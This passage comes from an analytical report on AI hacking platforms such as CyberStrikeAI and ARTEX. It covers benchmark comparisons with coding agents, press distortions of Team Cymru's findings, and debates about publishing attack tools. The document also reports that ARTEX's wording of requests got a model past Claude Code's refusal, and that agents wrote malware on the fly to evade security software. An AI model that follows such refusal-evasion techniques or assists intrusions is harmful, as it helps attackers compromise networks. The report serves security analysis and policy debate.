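| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Codex, 79.8% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | Claude Code and Codex, 45.5% each | CAI, 21.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Codex, 38.6 points | ARTEMIS, 53.2 points |

On the web challenges, the dedicated systems were ahead by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Dhakal and colleagues got a much larger gain by replacing GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.5 in plain Codex, which raised its average by 25 points to 92.3%. Some of this gain could come from GPT-5.5 having seen the public challenges in training, but it would take a lot of memorization to explain all of it.

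*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which introduced PentestGPT V2, advertises a 49% improvement on capture-the-flag benchmarks. The 5.2-point lead suggests that most of an improvement like that can disappear when the comparison is with a good coding agent running a similar model.

The surrounding software matters, but it doesn't have to be designed for security. With GPT-5, two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged about 53% and 50%, so Codex's lead over them was larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex. Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding two versions of security instructions to Codex, similar to those CyberStrikeAI's roles give its model, and Codex solved fewer challenges with either version. Two runs per version are too few to prove that the instructions did harm, but they give no sign of a large benefit.

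These comparisons are rough, because Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2. Budgets also differed, and about 40 of the challenges needed repairs before they would run. MAPTA, a dedicated design, was slightly cheaper, at about 21 cents per challenge compared with about 27 for Codex with GPT-5.

CAI's poor result is more surprising because Mayoral-Vilches and several co-authors work for the company that makes it. But CAI may have lost mainly because it stopped sooner. It stopped at $10 or 100 turns per challenge and ran only 386 commands in total, compared with 3,437 for Codex. Four of the harnesses running together and sharing their findings got the best result, 19 of 33, at more than three times the cost of Codex alone.

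### Longer and more complicated attacks

Tests on individual challenges may understate how much a platform helps an attacker, because a real intrusion can involve thousands of machines and days of work. In the university test, GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in CyAgent, a simpler security agent. But on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps mostly with planning and keeping track of a large network.

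The comparison between ARTEMIS and Codex is the best evidence here that dedicated software can add something substantial. However, each configuration was run only once, the people who built ARTEMIS ran the test, and the scoring rewarded technical difficulty. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, while the researchers counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, so getting Codex to continue might have closed part of the gap. Nearly half the findings ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5 were invalid, which would waste an inexperienced user's time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models can keep track of longer tasks themselves.

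Older research found a much larger effect. Check Point's *The Brain Behind Next-Generation Cyber Attacks* describes a 2025 study at Carnegie Mellon University in which leading models routinely failed at attacks across several machines. They did better with Incalmo, software that let them choose from a short list of high-level actions and kept a record of progress. Smaller models with Incalmo could beat larger ones without it. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled early and found nothing because its list of tasks was too rigid.

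Models have improved so quickly that a structure built around one generation's weaknesses can be useless to the next, or even hinder it. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a deliberately simple harness, cites evidence that the strongest models do well with very little structure, while smaller ones benefit from more. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a result from late 2025 was out of date by late 2026, when models could complete tasks about four times as long.

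The security company Cato Networks reached a more favourable conclusion about harnesses. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* reports that Cato connected GPT-5.5 and a cybersecurity version of that model to its own harness and had the agent attack a simulated company network. The agent started with an ordinary employee's login and the network's public address, and took full control of the network in six scenarios, in as little as 40 minutes. Cato said the best results came when its harness gave the model relevant context about the operation.

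This is impressive evidence of what a model and a harness can do together, but the article gives no results for GPT-5.5 without the harness. The same model in plain Codex solved over 90% of the web challenges, so it might have carried out much of the attack without one. Cato sells security products, and so do several companies that the article quotes praising their own harnesses.

### Beginners, experts and scale

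RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial focused on lower-skilled attackers, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the tests discussed so far measured beginners. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI tools. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reported that the benefit from AI in that trial had been statistically insignificant. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

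So at the time of the FortiGate break-ins, giving people AI didn't reliably turn them into competent attackers. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the participants used AI tools in general rather than a platform like CyberStrikeAI.

The findings changed within months. The follow-up compared agents with human participants and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes these skills "much more broadly available", even to people without special expertise. There is good reason to expect beginners to benefit now, because users need to know much less when an agent can complete a task by itself. But this is an inference from what agents can do, and real beginners may choose bad targets or fail to notice when an agent is wrong.

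A hacking contest in November 2025 points to that last problem. The training company Hack The Box set 36 challenges over 72 hours, and the AI teams connected their agents to the contest through MCP, with people supervising. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 AI teams completed more challenges than the 958 human-only teams. But according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the large gains went to experienced teams, and less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams signed up as either AI or human-only, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect who was keen to try agents. Still, the results suggest that in late 2025 experts were getting more out of agents than beginners.

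*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a much smaller study, shows how a beginner can get stuck. It followed a student with six years of IT experience but no hacking experience who used CAI to attempt five contest challenges. The student solved four. One of them took seven hours, against an average of under two for surveyed contestants, partly because CAI couldn't operate a debugging tool properly and the student had to do that work by hand. The student said CAI mainly provided a sense of where to start. The models used are now very old.

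Reports of real attacks give more support to the idea that one person can now do more. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July 2026, the security company Sygnia describes a lone attacker who finished in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks. In another case, which the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, one person used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack. A Sysdig analyst said somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

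The details of that attack make this less convincing. An analyst at another company, Expel, pointed out that the model may have made up the bitcoin address and that the attacker hadn't encrypted the data in a recoverable way. So the attacker caused damage but couldn't return the data, and may have had no way to collect a ransom. This is roughly what we would expect if agents let people attempt attacks that they don't understand.

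In the FortiGate break-ins too, AI seems to have done more to increase the number of victims than to help the operator break into harder targets.

Dedicated platforms could plausibly help attackers reach that scale, since they keep records and manage many tasks. The espionage group that CrowdStrike found using ARTEX is the clearest example, though we don't know how many organisations it would have reached with other software. Automation can also make attackers easier to detect. The incident-response company Arete notes that ARTEX often creates accounts rapidly and probes the same interfaces repeatedly, which gives defenders an early chance to spot it.

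### Whether coding agents make the platforms unnecessary

The test results support a strong objection to Team Cymru's forecast. If Codex or Claude Code does nearly as well as a dedicated system, or better, then publishing CyberStrikeAI gives attackers little they couldn't get from a coding agent. The FortiGate operator seems to have used a coding agent, Claude Code, along with custom tools.

One reply is that beginners need a ready-made platform. Researchers know how to set up a coding agent for security work, but a beginner may not know which tools exist or what to ask for. CyberStrikeAI's menus and explanations could help with both. This argument has some merit, especially since Schachner and Wachter's student found the lack of a starting point harder than the technical work.

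But CyberStrikeAI's packaging probably saves a beginner only a few hours or days of confusion, which would matter to someone idly curious but much less to someone who expects to make money. CyberStrikeAI doesn't come with most of its tools, whereas Kali Linux, the free operating system that Dhakal and colleagues used for their coding agents, has many of them preinstalled. A beginner can also ask a coding agent which tool to use.

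A stronger argument that such platforms help attackers is that they may avoid refusals. In the university test, Claude Code refused the task, while ARTEMIS got the same underlying model to do it. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how ARTEMIS organised and worded its requests. A platform that reliably avoided refusals would remove an obstacle that beginners are less able to get around alone. But MAPTA is also a dedicated system, and its model refused too, while Codex didn't. Providers also keep changing what their models will accept, so a platform could lose this advantage after an update.

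Attackers' choices are some evidence that the platforms help them. Several state-linked groups adopted ARTEX in 2026 even though coding agents were widely available. These groups have skilled staff, so ARTEX presumably saved them time or let them manage more targets at once. Benchmarks that count solved challenges would miss much of this benefit, because they don't measure how easily someone can keep track of dozens of compromised networks.

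Testing Team Cymru's claim about entry would take a different experiment, which none of these studies ran. Researchers could give beginners the same model, half of them through CyberStrikeAI and half through a plain coding agent with the same tools installed, and compare how many succeed against realistic targets. The CyberStrikeAI group would probably start faster and perhaps meet fewer refusals. But given how much Codex gained from newer models, a better model would probably help both groups more than CyberStrikeAI would help the group using it.

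## How the press, security professionals and the developer responded

Team Cymru had reported only a banner on one server and traffic between that server and FortiGate devices, but much of the press coverage in early March 2026 assumed that CyberStrikeAI had helped an attacker break into hundreds of firewalls. Within five days, news articles had added new intrusions, more servers and a data theft, none of which appear in Team Cymru's report.

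### How the claim changed as it spread

The Hacker News wrote that the attacker had used the platform "to execute the attacks". The evidence in its next paragraph was much weaker than that claim. It said that Team Cymru had looked into an address the attacker used for mass scanning. The article also said that Amazon had named Claude and DeepSeek, but Amazon had not named the AI services, and other researchers identified them.

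Team Cymru is partly responsible for the stronger reading. Its article never says that CyberStrikeAI carried out the break-ins, but a journalist in a hurry could easily conclude that the company had watched the software attack firewalls. Team Cymru predicts a rise in "automated, AI-driven targeting of vulnerable edge devices" (equipment such as firewalls that sits between a network and the internet) and compares this to what happened to the FortiGate devices. It also says the 21 addresses indicate a sharp increase in "operational usage", although it doesn't report what anyone did with the software on 20 of them.

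BleepingComputer's report stayed closer to the evidence. Its opening, reposted in Brownie2019's forum thread *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*, said that the platform "was used by the same threat actor" behind the campaign. This doesn't specify what the operator used it for, but even "used" goes slightly beyond what a banner can show. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*, a brief based on BleepingComputer's report, then said that the attackers had used the platform "in new intrusions", although Team Cymru had reported none. The brief correctly said that one of the 21 addresses, not all of them, had communicated with FortiGate devices.

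Apostol (2026), in the TechNadu article *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries*, wrote that the attackers compromised the firewalls "utilizing 21 IP addresses" linked to China-based infrastructure. Team Cymru listed the 21 addresses only as CyberStrikeAI servers and connected just one of them, in Switzerland, to the campaign.

Apostol also told administrators to apply all critical firmware patches immediately. AWS had reported that the operator got in through weak passwords on exposed login pages, not unpatched flaws. Patching is generally a good idea, but a fully patched firewall with a weak password and an exposed login page would still have let the operator in, so this advice may be the mistake that mattered most to readers. A reply in the forum thread went further and listed a specific flaw in Fortinet's single sign-on service to patch.

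CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) reported that Team Cymru saw the 21 addresses "Between January 20 and 26". The period ended on 26 February, so the article shortened 38 days to seven and made the software seem to spread more than five times as fast. It also linked the platform to the "threat actor" behind the break-ins, then said in the next sentence that "That developer" is believed to have ties to the Chinese government. A reader could easily conclude that the developer had broken into the firewalls.

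The most serious error appeared in a Taiwanese newspaper, the Liberty Times, on 7 March. It quoted a Facebook post by Shen Jung-chin (沈榮欽), an associate professor at York University in Canada, who wrote that the developer had been caught stealing data from Taiwan and South Korea. Much of the post closely follows The Hacker News' article, which lists the stolen data among Knownsec's leaked files and says only that the developer "has interacted with" the company. Team Cymru reports only one interaction, the developer's post to Knownsec's tool-sharing project. Neither The Hacker News nor Team Cymru accuses the developer of stealing anything. The newspaper therefore printed a criminal accusation against an individual, apparently because someone had misread a sentence about Knownsec. It also claimed in its headline that China had developed AI to attack Taiwan and other countries, which Team Cymru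 hadn't reported.

Nearly all of these errors made the story more alarming. The articles also make Team Cymru's finding look independently confirmed, though they only retell its post or one another's summaries of it. None cites a victim's logs or a record from the platform, so together they are no better evidence about the break-ins than the original post.

### The dispute over publishing attack tools

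David Shipley of Beauceron Security, a Canadian security-training company, told CSO Online that it was "irresponsible" to release a tool so sophisticated and potentially harmful as public open source. He said ethical hackers could use earlier tools responsibly, but compared the arrival of CyberStrikeAI to going "from muskets to AK-47s". He also expected lawmakers to overreact in ways that would harm good-faith research.

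Someone can hold both views, thinking that a developer shouldn't have published a program and that a law against publishing it would do more harm. Such a law would be hard to write, because a definition broad enough to cover CyberStrikeAI could also cover the scanners that administrators run on their own networks.

The same dispute arose long before language models. H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework for running exploits, in 2003, and critics objected that it would let unskilled people break into systems. Criminals did use it, but it also became a standard tool for testing and training. Cobalt Strike's makers sold their product and screened the buyers, but criminals used cracked copies. In *Open-source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle*, a blog post for the security company Hadrian, Zafar (2026) sees CyberStrikeAI as the latest case of this pattern rather than the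 start of a new era. In Zafar's account, researchers find a technique, someone turns it into a tool, others combine tools into a framework, and open publication spreads the framework to attackers.

Supporters of open publication argue that security teams need the same tools as attackers. Mohammad Osama, who wrote HexStrike AI, made this case in September 2025 in iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. He accepted that attackers would use such tools to exploit new flaws sooner, but said defenders could use the same technology to detect attacks and patch their systems faster. The argument is strongest for organisations that can't afford a professional penetration test, because a free tool may be their only realistic way to find the weaknesses an attacker would find.

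AI agents strengthen this argument in one way, because they reduce the skill needed to run a test as well as an attack. The organisations with the fewest experts could gain the most. But after finding a weakness, defenders still have to install a patch or change the settings, perhaps overnight to avoid interrupting the business, while an attacker can use the finding at once. A new tool may therefore favour attackers at first, even if it helps defenders more once they have fixed the weaknesses it finds easily.

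Another defence is that the components were already public, so publishing CyberStrikeAI gave criminals little they didn't have. Zafar agrees that the platform contains no new attack technique and that its importance lies in organising existing tools into one workflow. (Zafar doesn't use this to defend publication, and thinks open source speeds up misuse.)

Shipley's side can fairly reply that criminals could always download scanners and exploits, but many lacked the skill to choose the next step, and an AI agent can now do much of that for them. However, most of this skill comes from the model. General coding agents did nearly as well as dedicated systems in several tests, so keeping CyberStrikeAI private would have left most of the added danger in place. Keeping a platform private would matter more if it got models to do work they would otherwise refuse.

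The skill is also hard to remove from the models. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that a model needs the same knowledge to find and fix flaws as to exploit them, much as doctors who learn to treat poisoning also learn how to poison.

Open publication also helps defenders recognise a tool. Team Cymru could find CyberStrikeAI servers because the software returned its own name. Security companies can download the code and write detection rules before they see an attack, which they cannot do with a criminal's private tools. In the FortiGate case, researchers learned about ARXON and CHECKER2 only because the operator had left the files exposed.

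AI weakens this benefit too. Italy's computer security incident response team, quoted by The Hacker News in November, said that agents in recent campaigns had written malicious code in real time to evade security software on victims' machines. A detection rule based on CyberStrikeAI's published code won't recognise a script that a model wrote during the attack. It can still catch the platform's banner or implant until an attacker changes them. A coding agent could probably do that in minutes using the published code, so detection will work best against careless users.

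I think CyberStrikeAI's defenders have the better case for the version that existed during the break-ins, since it mostly connected public tools to a commercially available model. Their case weakened in the spring, when the developer added software for controlling compromised machines, although free alternatives such as Sliver already existed. Attackers later used CyberStrikeAI's implant against real victims.

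### GitHub's rules and whether it acted

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosted CyberStrikeAI and had already faced a dispute about such code. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's exploit code for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server while attackers were exploiting them. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reported that many people alleged GitHub had acted at Microsoft's urging, while GitHub said its policies prohibited code for flaws under active attack. After a public consultation, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced clearer rules that explicitly allowed dual-use security research.

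GitHub still allows it. Under its policy, GitHub assumes that authors have good intentions and says that publication has "educational value" and is a net benefit to the security community. It prohibits using its platform to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware to victims or managing command-and-control servers.

In rare cases of "very widespread abuse", GitHub may restrict access to a dual-use project to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses its platform to distribute exploits or malware. It usually does this by making people log in to see the content, and removes the content only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub says they aren't meant to purge every copy of a tool.

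Under these rules, GitHub had little reason to act in March. Researchers had publicly identified only one malicious user, and the evidence indicated that the software was on that user's own server. By late November the abuse was more widespread, but GitHub could still have argued that attackers were downloading CyberStrikeAI to prepare for attacks, not using GitHub to deliver anything to victims.

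There is no sign that GitHub restricted the project. A copy of the project page shows it online in June under the developer's account, and The Hacker News cites an archived page from 10 October. These snapshots don't rule out a short restriction between them. When the original disappeared in November, ThreatBook said the removal was its own decision, and independent copies were still on GitHub on 30 November.

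GitHub also recommends including a disclaimer with potentially harmful research. The developer may have added CyberStrikeAI's notice about authorized testing partly to follow this advice.

### The developer's statements

The Hacker News reported the developer's most direct public statement: "everything shared here is purely for research and learning". The article doesn't present it as a reply to Team Cymru. Developers of hacking tools often post such notices. Both an honest researcher and someone who expected criminals to use the software would write one, so it reveals little about the developer's intentions.

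The word "purely" was at best incomplete by June, when the project page included a request for donations through WeChat Pay and Alipay. ThreatBook bought the project in September. Many open-source authors accept donations, so asking for them isn't evidence of dishonesty. Under the terms on the page, users also needed written authorization for their tests, but the software was released under the Apache License 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use it for.

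None of the March articles by The Hacker News, CSO Online, TechNadu and the Liberty Times includes a response from the developer to Team Cymru's allegations or mentions asking for one. The project page from June doesn't mention the break-ins or the removed CNNVD award, but it links to a Discord server and a WeChat group, where the developer could have responded without journalists noticing.

ARTEX's developer, who goes by Autumn-27, reacted very differently in October, after CrowdStrike connected the tool to attacks on South Korean banks. Reuters' *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* reports that Autumn-27 ended public releases a day later, citing misuse. The developer said the tool was meant to help organisations test their security, opposed illegal use and denied responsibility for it.

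CyberStrikeAI's developer kept releasing new versions after Team Cymru's report. Within about two months, the free version included a command-and-control framework, which made it more useful for controlling compromised machines. By then the developer had probably seen the widespread reports that an intruder had installed the software. Continuing to work on a dual-use tool isn't evidence of criminal intent, but critics could fairly object to the decision to add the framework, whether or not the developer had any ties to the Chinese government.

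### Amazon, Fortinet and the AI companies

Amazon's report came out before Thomas's and didn't name CyberStrikeAI. The March articles quote nobody from Amazon, Fortinet, Anthropic or DeepSeek about the platform, so they don't show whether those companies agreed with Team Cymru. The companies may have commented elsewhere.

Amazon and the AI companies would be much better placed than outside commentators to determine what the software did. Amazon had examined the operator's plans and code, so it could say whether they mentioned CyberStrikeAI. The wording of CyberStrikeAI's tool descriptions was public, so the AI companies could search for it in any records they kept of the operator's requests. Fortinet would probably know less, because its devices might record login attempts from the operator's server but not which program made them.

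### ThreatBook's withdrawal of the free version

ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version in November, blaming misuse by attackers. (A headline in Infosecurity Magazine calls ThreatBook the software's creator, but the article says the company acquired the project.) ThreatBook still defended the technology as neutral and useful for testing. It said that the most advanced attack technologies should be "solely used by security teams", which is an argument for controlled access instead of open publication.

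ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to withdraw the free version. Its news releases show that it launched RedAgents, a penetration-testing product, on 16 October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that RedAgents gives verified businesses access to CyberStrikeAI Pro and ARTEX Pro. The company removed a free competitor to its own product six weeks after the launch. The concern about misuse could still be genuine, since several reports of attacks involving CyberStrikeAI had appeared that autumn. Rapid7, by contrast, kept a free version of Metasploit after buying it in 2009.

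The ARTEX case suggests that the withdrawal won't do much to stop attackers. Five weeks after Autumn-27 took the original offline, the FBI said it was still available from independent forks, archived copies and localised versions, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* adds that rebranded versions were circulating. By late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had "almost doubled" since October, The Hacker News reported. That figure covers more than ARTEX and includes legitimate uses, but it gives no sign that closing one popular project had slowed the spread of such tools.

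Old copies of CyberStrikeAI may gradually break as AI companies change their services, but a programmer or a coding agent could repair many of the faults. ThreatBook warned that forks could compromise their users' security. The company benefits if the warning sends people to its paid product, but the risk is real because someone could alter a copy to leak a tester's findings. Attackers who already have the software can keep using it, while honest testers now have to check a stranger's copy or pay for the closed version.
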